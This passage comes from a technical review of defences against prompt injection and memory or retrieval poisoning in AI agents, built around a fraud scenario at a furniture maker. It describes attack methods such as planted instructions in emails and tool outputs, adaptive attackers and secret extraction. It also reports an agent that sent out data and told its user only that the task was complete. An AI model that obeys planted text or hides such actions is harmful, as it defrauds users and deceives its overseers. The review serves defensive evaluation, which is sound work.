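In the last case the assistant does nothing forbidden. The employee asked for a number, the quarantined model found one in the retrieved passages, and the rules allow employees to read their own mail. CaMeL can block an unauthorised payment, but it doesn't tell the employee that the account number is false, so the employee may still type 7745 into the bank's website by hand. Debenedetti and colleagues accept this limit, noting for example that planted text could still change what a summary of an email says. The labels could help if the assistant displayed them, since an employee who noticed "from an outside email" next to the number might ring Northgate.

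CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for MELON. An undefended agent completed 84%, or about seven more tasks. (An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which raises costs for a company that pays by the token.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the security provable, meaning that planted text can't add actions to the plan or send data where the rules forbid it. This holds even if the models are easy to fool, so it is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate. But the guarantee requires a correct interpreter and sensible rules, and someone at the furniture maker has to write those rules. If they forget to restrict which accounts can be paid, CaMeL will follow its program and pay the fraudster.

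The design doesn't suit tasks whose steps depend on a document's contents. If an employee says "do whatever Northgate's onboarding form asks," the privileged model can't plan the steps because it never reads the form.

### FIDES and the Agents Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks labels, a technique called information-flow control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as aiming to prevent indirect injection "deterministically", so that the protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planning model in FIDES can choose its next step as it goes. The system can hide untrusted text in a variable so that the planner doesn't read it. If the planner does read it, the whole context is labelled untrusted, and the rules can then block tool calls that could have serious consequences.

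Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a design guideline for AI agents. It lists three properties: the agent reads untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An unsupervised agent should have at most two of them in any session. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the risky steps, or the system should check them in another reliable way.

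The purchasing assistant has all three properties if it reads the shared mailbox, searches contracts and opens web pages. Removing the web tool would stop the theft of Northgate's prices by that route, but it is hard to recognise every route by which data can leave. Before EchoLeak, few people would have counted an image in Copilot's answer as outside communication. The rule also doesn't stop the false bank notice, because an assistant that only reads emails and contracts has just two of the properties and can still repeat the fraudster's number.

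Requiring user approval only works as a limit if software enforces it. OpenAI gives Astra a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation, such as before a purchase. In deliberately difficult office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time without the policy and 4.3% with it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. These tests cover the models' own mistakes as much as attacks, and the tasks were harder than normal work. Even so, 4.3% is a poor rate for a payment system, and payment software that blocked unapproved transactions would work whether or not Astra asked first.

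### An audit of one benchmark

A company choosing between these designs needs trustworthy tests of them. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for tool-call mediation, in which software inspects each tool call that the model proposes before letting it run. CaMeL's last step is a form of this. The September 2026 audit found four kinds of defect:

| Defect | Effect |
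|---|---|
| The test software failed to insert planted instructions | 39 of 43 attacks (91%) never reached the agent |
| It counted an attack as successful if the agent used a certain tool, whatever it did with the tool | Attack success of 21.7% instead of 1.2% |
| It blamed the defence for missing files and for the model's own failures | False rejections of 10.3% instead of 6.7% |
| It kept no record of individual runs | No separate figure, but it concealed the other defects |

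One of Shaw's scenarios shows how the second defect arises. A user asks the agent to check a list of suppliers against a database, and a hidden comment in the list contains instructions to look up the suppliers' bank accounts and email the details to an outsider. The user's task and the attack both need the database tool, so an agent that did the task and ignored the comment could still count as hijacked. Shaw rescored the records of 258 attack runs and found 53 wrongly marked as successful attacks.

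The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% in the audited benchmark to 0% in Shaw's corrected test. The model opened the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed its instructions. Shaw rightly doesn't conclude that Llama is safe, since the attacks came from a fixed list and cruder or better-adjusted ones might work.

The corrected results give little evidence about which defence is best. Only one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger model, when it had no defence. Giving it only the tools that each request needed stopped that attack, while a second model acting as a judge missed it. Shaw found no statistically significant difference between the defences on Terra. For Llama, the same restriction on tools raised the number of failed harmless tasks from one to two out of 12 (8.3% to 16.7%).

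The corrected test still has a problem. Shaw points out that a system with no defence can't falsely reject anything, yet the corrected results give the undefended Terra a false-rejection rate of 7.7%, so the measure evidently still includes some of the model's own failures. The audit was done by one independent researcher and doesn't name the benchmark, which makes it hard to check how common such defects are. Still, it is a good reason to ask for the records behind any headline rate, including a very low one.

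### The reply from those who favour detection

Supporters of detection can accept most of this and still object that these defenses make the assistant less useful. AgentDojo's designers chose the tasks and tools in advance, so the loss of seven tasks out of 97 may understate the effect on real work. An employee may want the assistant to read a supplier's email and deal with whatever is in it, which is the kind of work that a fixed plan handles worst. If the assistant asks for approval too often, employees may start clicking "yes" without reading, which would make the approval step useless as a protection.

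However, detectors also reduce performance on ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o, MELON lowered the success rate on harmless AgentDojo tasks by 12 percentage points, compared with seven for CaMeL. The two experiments used different models and setups, so they don't show that CaMeL reduces performance less, but they make it hard to argue that limited permissions are uniquely harmful to performance.

The browser figures are better evidence for detection. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Later models resist more by themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the safeguards, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misbehaviour.

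Someone also has to notice the attack. In Shaw's one successful attack on Terra, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the original task was complete. A well-designed limit can also stop an attack without anyone noticing. When CaMeL's program has no step that opens a web address, the planted instruction fails without triggering an alert, and nobody learns that a fraudster is writing to the shared mailbox. The fraudster can then try another supplier or telephone the accounts department.

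David C recommends monitoring as well as limits, and suggests looking at failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. Permission checks can produce some of the clearest alerts, because a payment to an account outside the supplier register breaks a definite rule. Shaw argues that tests should measure whether a defence reports the attacks it blocks. At the furniture maker, if the system blocks a payment to 7745, it should alert someone in finance as well as show the employee an error, since the attempt may be the first sign that an intruder is using Northgate's mailbox.

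## Do detection scores hold on ordinary company traffic?

Finance staff will act on an alert about a blocked payment only if earlier alerts were worth reading. How often an alert is right depends on both the detector and how rare attacks are. Most published tests don't show the effect of rarity, because a large share of their examples are attacks.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Suppose the furniture maker's assistant reads 1,000,000 tool outputs a year, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. Its detector catches 82.2% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured these rates for Horizon-Labs, a small open detector that was the best of fifteen on the agent benchmark AgentDojo.

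The detector catches about 82 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. About one alarm in 123 is a real attack.

In general, if π is the share of outputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are this rare, improving *d* hardly helps. A detector that caught every attack would raise the share of real alarms from 0.8% to only 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 7.6%. The rarity of attacks matters just as much:

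| Attacks among tool outputs | Attacks caught per million outputs | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,220 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 822 | 9,990 | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

The last row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites an estimate close to 1% for CVs. No published figure covers a company's mailboxes and supplier portals. If a recruiter's assistant and a purchasing assistant ran the same detector, nearly half of one team's alarms could therefore be real and almost none of the other's.

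An output with a high detector score can still be unlikely to be an attack if attacks are rare. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and 99% of the training texts that score 0.99 are attacks, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one output in 10,000 is an attack in actual use, the odds for the same score become 99 to 9,999, so the output has about a 1% chance of being an attack.

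Figures from real browsing look similar. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.09 million unique pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The set consisted of every page the agent's classifier flagged, plus a daily sample of pages containing suspicious phrases. Three frontier models judged each page twice. Only 5.3% of the pages received at least four of the six votes for containing an injection, so about 19 in 20 were probably harmless.

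Even a very low false-positive rate can be too high when real injections are rare. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues wrongly matched fewer than one web page in 100,000, but more than half of the 20,350 pages it matched were harmless.

False alarms also add up within a task. If the system stops a task whenever the detector flags an output, a 1% false-positive rate stops 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of harmless ten-output tasks, assuming errors are independent. In practice, a detector that flags one payment confirmation will probably flag the next, because they look alike. Fewer tasks then fail overall, but an employee who makes payments may have every payment task stopped.

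### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own tool outputs

Liu tested whether a detector's score on a public benchmark predicts how it behaves inside an agent. The test required tool outputs known to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs. All 339 were harmless because the simulated mailboxes and bank records contained no planted text.

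To make injected outputs, Liu planted an AgentDojo attack everywhere an outsider could write, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt at labelling had searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search labelled every output that contained one of the longer attacks as harmless.

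Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and planted instructions in the shop's product names. A third test used BIPIA, with attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. Wen and colleagues tried InstructDetector on the same benchmark. The fifteen detectors were small classifiers released between 2023 and 2026. Liu also tested two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as task-aware judges.

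The table shows the two judges and seven of the detectors. The first column of figures uses each detector's default threshold, and the other columns use the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
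| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

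A company that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold enough to fix the false alarms made it miss nearly all the attacks. PIGuard's designers had trained it not to flag harmless text for containing words like "ignore", yet it gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that said only "Password updated."

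ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of harmless AgentDojo tasks and 80.3% of those on τ-bench. A buyer could not have predicted this from its results on ordinary prose, where it flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Some detectors instead raise more false alarms on prose. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs but 18.2% of general text, so it might suit an assistant that mostly reads database records better than one that reads correspondence.

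Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests put the detectors in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false-positive rates, it was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. Testing a detector on one kind of tool output therefore helps somewhat to predict its false alarms on another, but helps very little to predict which attacks it will catch.

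False alarms also tend to cluster in the same tasks. AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs. If those alarms were spread at random, they would have stopped about 70% of tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%.

These numbers favour the detectors in two ways. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same outputs used for the test, whereas a company has to set it in advance. The attacks also came from fixed lists.

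### What the training data accounts for

Two of the fifteen developers published enough for Liu to check their detectors' training data. PIGuard's contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. Liu scored it only on attacks from the other half, but these came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Its 95.1% score is therefore a valid result on material similar to its training data.

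PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. When the instructions were placed inside product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new ones. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

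Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with instructions planted in them. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs, and advises companies to prefer a detector trained on material like their own.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Sheltron is the only other detector with reported training on agent data, and it caught just 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did far better with no reported training on such data. Liu's search would also have missed reworded copies because it found only exact ones.

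All but one detector missed most of the BIPIA attacks that tell the assistant to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the others 20% or less. The judges have a related gap. Liu asked them only about actions the user hadn't requested, and the Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered.

Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records, so that PIGuard read only the values, cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% without reducing detection at the default threshold. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks.

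### Probes that recognise the moment

Detectors that read a model's hidden states can also take shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath studied linear probes on six open models doing AgentDojo tasks. In the usual test, the attack examples come from the moment just after the agent reads planted text, and the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two sets therefore differ in timing and length as well as in whether an attack is present.

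Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used no data from the model, only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three giving the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. An excellent score in the usual test is therefore no evidence that a probe has detected an injection.

They then built harder comparisons for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task with nothing planted. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice, such as a changed meeting time, inside the attack's formatting. A third case has an ordinary instruction meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

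Standard probes flagged most of these, so Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as examples of harmless text. They also added attacks stripped of their formatting and switched to a different classifier. To separate the effects, they tested the new classifier on the old data too. These are medians across the six models at the default threshold:

| Applications | Test case flagged | Standard probe | New classifier, old data | New classifier, matched data |
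|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| | Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| | Instructions to a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| | Unformatted attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| New | Clean twins | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| | Look-alikes | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| | Instructions to a person | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| | Unformatted attacks | 95% | 89% | 58% |

This clearly worked in familiar applications, where false alarms fell steeply and detection barely changed. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed far more unformatted attacks. The results also varied by model. When Kale and Vishwanath set each probe to flag 5% of clean twins, the matched data clearly helped on two of the six models and made little difference or slightly hurt performance on the others.

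Thresholds transferred poorly as well. With the standard probe, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications flagged 2–11% in new ones. With the matched version, the range was 1–7%. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched version caught 74%. A strict threshold set on an application's own traffic can apparently hide most of the damage done by a shortcut.

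Text classifiers also struggle with unfamiliar material. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its own test data still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real.) Training on harmless prompts that resembled attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so a company shouldn't expect a third of its traffic to trigger alarms, though its IT department might come closer to that rate than most departments.

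*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that failed more completely. The original test had measured false alarms only in sessions that contained an attack. In a new test, agents recalled harmless facts, such as meeting times, and emailed a status update. The detector flagged every session in which the agent took the sensible precaution of checking its memory before sending the email, and no others.

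### Poisoning filters and the repeated question

Filters for false documents can also score well without detecting false claims. Most are tested against PoisonedRAG, an attack that puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, and a filter can detect that question instead, as TRIS mostly did.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, checked 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences for giveaways in the planted passages. In at least eight, the planted passages contained the question. Five others had a different giveaway, such as passages of unusual length or the same text repeated several times. Two had neither, and Kumar and Sahaym couldn't tell for the remaining six. Twelve of the 21 didn't report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

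They then took PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the question. The search still retrieved 93% of them. RAGuard, the filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the question, did much worse:

| Planted passages | RAGuard's AUROC | Attacks missed | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Without the question | 0.758 | 76.3% | 6.1% |

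A simple rule that checked for little more than the question beat RAGuard, missing none of the original poisoned passages and flagging 2.5% of the genuine ones. When the question was removed from the poisoned passages, the rule missed 88% of them. A fraudster writing to the furniture maker has no reason to begin with an employee's exact question, and a subject line like "Change of bank details" would look more natural.

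The paper's title refers to a different failure, in which the filter still ranks attacks above harmless passages but its threshold no longer separates them. If harmless passages score between 0.01 and 0.05 and attacks between 0.2 and 0.4, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches no attacks. A filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves failed in nearly this way. When they padded short medical attacks to normal length with shuffled words, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of attacks at its usual threshold. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1%.

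The false alarm rate depended heavily on the documents. TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 1.4% of genuine passages from a medical collection, about 15% from a legal one and 66.5% from a collection of companies' financial reports. The last result fits the earlier worry that clustering would mistake near-identical invoices for planted copies, although Kumar and Sahaym didn't establish the cause.

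Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and most of its results come from re-implementations of other people's filters, including RAGuard. They report that a fault in an earlier version of one re-implementation made that filter appear to block most genuine documents. Each collection had only 40 test questions, and the deleted question might matter more to retrieval in a collection of millions. For TrustRAG, however, they ran the released code, which removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it. TrustRAG mainly relies on finding several similar passages, and they remain similar after the question is deleted. The survey and the deletion test are simple enough for others to check, and they give good reason not to trust a headline detection rate on PoisonedRAG.

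### A cheap filter followed by a slower check

Supporters of detection can reply that a first filter can screen every output with little computation and, instead of blocking the suspicious ones, pass them to a larger, slower model that can read the user's request and the conversation. A false alarm then adds a second of computing time instead of making the task fail. Kale and Vishwanath note that companies already build defences this way.

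If the two checks make independent errors, their rates multiply:

d = d₁ × d₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

The false-positive rate can fall a long way, but the second check can never recover an attack that the first one missed.

Chen and colleagues provide rates and prices for frontier models as checkers of web pages. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% of clean pages in HTML, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 97% of attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0% and caught about 80%. Checking 1,000 pages cost between $18.95 and $180.61 with the frontier models, compared with about $0.18 for a small detector that they trained themselves. Applying these figures to the furniture maker's million outputs gives a rough comparison:

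| Arrangement | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 82 | 9,999 | $180 |
| First filter, then Opus 5.5's rates | 66 | about 400 | $370–2,000 |
| First filter, then Astra's rates | 79 | about 1,430 | $370–2,000 |
| Astra's rates on every output | 97 | about 143,000 | $19,000–181,000 |

Screening in two stages is clearly better than sending everything to a frontier model, which costs far more and produces more alarms than staff can handle. The results in the middle rows are probably too favorable, because the second check may misclassify the same outputs as the first filter. On the other hand, the clean pages in this test were copies of pages where someone had planted an injection, and ordinary tool outputs might be easier to classify.

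Chen and colleagues also asked fifteen models to carry out tasks on pages with injections and, in a separate test, to say whether the pages contained any. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in the separate test. This supports running a separate check, since a model that obeys planted text during a task may still recognise it when asked only to look for it.

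Kale and Vishwanath estimated how long the second checks would take, assuming that attacks make up 1% of outputs and that each check takes one second and is always right. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. Their own probe sent 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in training, each probe sent around 20,000, which would take less than six hours.

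Office traffic would probably raise these figures, since invoices contain requests for payment and colleagues often ask each other for things. Kale and Vishwanath projected that if a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the stricter threshold would lead to about 50,000 checks instead of 20,000. A computer could still handle that many. A person who needed two minutes per alarm would take 336 hours to review even the 10,081 alarms in the first example.

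### Choosing a threshold

Before letting a detector block anything, a company can measure its own false-positive rate by running the detector silently for a few weeks and recording every score, along with the tool or mailbox each output came from. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the share of outputs flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Staff should still review the highest-scoring outputs in case one is a real attack.

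Showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms takes a large sample of harmless outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would also flag none about 5% of the time, and that rate would produce 9,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs. As a rule of thumb, zero false alarms in *n* varied outputs shows that the rate is probably below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. Thousands of copies of the same payment confirmation would provide little more evidence than one copy.

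The number of alarms people can review limits how many outputs the system can flag. A million outputs a year is about 4,000 per working day, so if the finance team can review ten alarms a day, the whole system can flag at most 0.25% of outputs. The company should also count how many tasks of each kind every threshold would stop, since an average could hide an assistant that fails on every supplier payment.

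Silent running can't measure the detection rate, because the traffic might not include any attacks. To measure it, the company can use Liu's method and replay the same tool calls on copies of its own records, once clean and once with planted text. The planted text should include false notices as well as commands, and the clean versions should include genuine changes of bank details and ordinary requests between colleagues.

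If reviewing an alarm takes $5 of staff time, the first filter alone costs about $610 per attack caught. Adding a second check with Opus 5.5's rates cuts that to about $36, plus computing costs, but lets through 16 more attacks out of 100. A finance team protecting large payments might accept the higher price, while a team that only summarises newsletters might not. The company could set different thresholds for the two teams, and it should repeat the measurements whenever a software update changes the format of the tool outputs.

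## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Most of the tests described so far used static attacks, which researchers take from a fixed list and don't adjust to the defence. Real attackers can also use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the defence. For example, a fraudster whose first email fails can see what happened and write a better one.

Suppose the furniture maker tests a detector on 200 fixed emails and ten of them get through and work, an attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who finds one of those ten can keep sending it and succeed nearly every time. With *s* for the chance that an email succeeds:

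average *s* on the list ≤ highest *s* on the list ≤ highest *s* of any email an attacker could write

A static test measures the share of a fixed set of attacks that a detector stops, but a determined attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets through. The detector's 95% success rate in the static test is therefore an upper bound on its protection against attackers who adapt, and the true figure could be far lower. The 95% is a fairer estimate for attackers who copy their text from elsewhere, as many people who plant instructions on web pages seem to do.

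### What an attacker can learn from the replies

To adapt, an attacker needs some sign of whether an attempt worked. How much they get depends on their position:

| Attacker | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Stranger who emails the shared mailbox | Usually nothing, unless the attack works and data or money arrives; an automatic rejection would also tell them something |
| Supplier with a portal account | Status messages about the documents they upload |
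| Employee, or intruder using an employee's account | Full answers, listed sources and refusals |
| Anyone who buys the same assistant or downloads the same detector | All of the above, as often as they like |

The last row is the most worrying for a company that uses standard products, because the attacker can practise on a private copy and the company sees only the finished email. But that copy won't contain the company's documents, custom rules or list of test questions, so the attacker still has to guess how those will affect the result.

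### Seven defences under both kinds of attack

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences before presenting their own. Earlier sections mentioned four of them: Prompt Guard, PIGuard, DataSentinel and MELON. The fifth, MetaSecAlign, is a successor to SecAlign. The other two change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks retrieved text as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text.

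The static test ran five fixed attacks on 420 cases from AgentDojo. The adaptive test used six automated attackers that watched what the agent did and revised the planted text, with at most a few hundred tries per case. This table shows the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind against Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Defence | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
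| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Across the seven defences, the average rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. The rise was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points. The ranking of the defences also changed. PIGuard did much better than sandwiching in the static tests, but little better than no defence against adaptive attacks.

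The two columns are not directly comparable. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases, and chose ones where a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. This choice probably raised the adaptive figures, though it's unlikely to explain all of PIGuard's 44-point increase, since the undefended model's figure rose by only 11 points.

The figures for adaptive attacks may also be too low. With no defence, a fixed attack had already succeeded in all 40 cases, but the best adaptive attacker succeeded in only 23. Since it failed in cases where an attack was known to work, a more capable attacker would presumably do better against the defended models too.

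RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, trains the model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. An automated attacker supplies the training examples and is rewarded both for successful attacks and for finding new kinds of attack. On average, the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA 2.9% of the time on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama, compared with 12.5% and 5.0% against MetaSecAlign. The most effective attack against RETA succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%).

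This is a good result on Qwen, but on Llama the average difference between RETA and MetaSecAlign is half a case. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, agents with RETA also completed fewer of their users' tasks, 56% compared with 69% for MetaSecAlign. He and colleagues found that the model sometimes rejected outside data that it needed for the task, which at the furniture maker might mean ignoring the amount on a genuine invoice. In other cases it correctly wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

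### What Google learned from Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind had reported a similar gap a year earlier. Shi and colleagues built simulated conversations containing private details, such as a passport number, and used three automated methods to write planted text that would make Gemini send the details to an attacker.

They first tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, text tuned against the defended model did at least as well as text tuned against the undefended one. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the automated search poor feedback without making the model much safer. A fair test should therefore try both kinds of text and report whichever does better.

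Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this sort. A set of 1,799 prompts written to defeat Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. When they reran the attack methods on Gemini 2.5 itself, the highest success rate was 94.6% in a calendar task and 53.6% in an email task.

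Those figures are for the model alone, without the safeguards in Google's products. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to reveal private information cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same instruction, the rate for Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this task came from the instruction. The instruction would be awkward for a company, though, because employees often want an assistant to share private information with the right person.

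These models are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about Gemini 4 Argon. But the comparison between old and new prompts is still useful to anyone reading a developer's claim that its latest model resists last year's attacks.

### An email assistant attacked by 839 people

The public contest in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, is probably the closest of these tests to a company setting. It used a simulated email assistant with a mailbox, a search step and several defences. Contestants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. In the hardest setting, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

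Contestants knew which defences they faced but never saw the assistant's answers. After each attempt, they learned which steps had worked, including whether the search had found their email and whether a detector had flagged it. A stranger emailing a real company would learn much less. Contestants also faced no penalty for failed attempts.

In the first phase, which ended in February 2025, teams made about 371,000 attempts, and fewer than 1% succeeded at every step. This sounds like strong protection, but teams could try as often as they liked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the teams that tried a setting eventually beat it. The second column below is for the hardest setting with GPT-4o-mini, and the third averages over all four settings:

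| Defence | Teams that got through | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | Not reported |

Combining the defences helped a lot, but about one team in six still got past them. The averages in the last column exclude teams that never succeeded. They also vary widely, so a few very persistent teams may have raised them.

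Getting past a detector seems to have made the attacks weaker. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. Some of the unflagged emails may have been harmless probes rather than attacks, which would exaggerate the difference.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. They had changed so many things that they can't say which change was responsible. The contestants had also improved. In a later replay, the original text classifier caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second, while the judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%.

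The organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. A company would probably need an even lower false-alarm rate, and the classifiers would then catch fewer attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed contest emails on models outside the contest. MetaSecAlign followed the instructions in 32% of them and GPT-5 in 23%, although under 5% of attacks had succeeded against either model on earlier benchmarks. No one had adapted the emails to these models, so a fixed list of attacks can still be a hard test if people wrote them while trying to beat a working defence.

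### Nine configurations and one survivor

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long defences could protect three passwords and access codes stored in a system prompt. Their automated attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from every reply. They ran the main tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

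Five defences that relied on adding instructions to the prompt or screening the attacker's messages leaked all three secrets after 39 to 277 rounds. None of the five had leaked all three in a 25-round test. Only the two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing in 500 rounds. An output filter is ordinary software that checks each reply for forbidden text before anyone receives it.

Deep and colleagues conclude that security limits belong in application code, not in the model under attack. That advice is sensible and fits the case for limited permissions, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted a leak only if a reply contained exact text from that prompt. The test could therefore hardly have recorded a leak that the filter missed.

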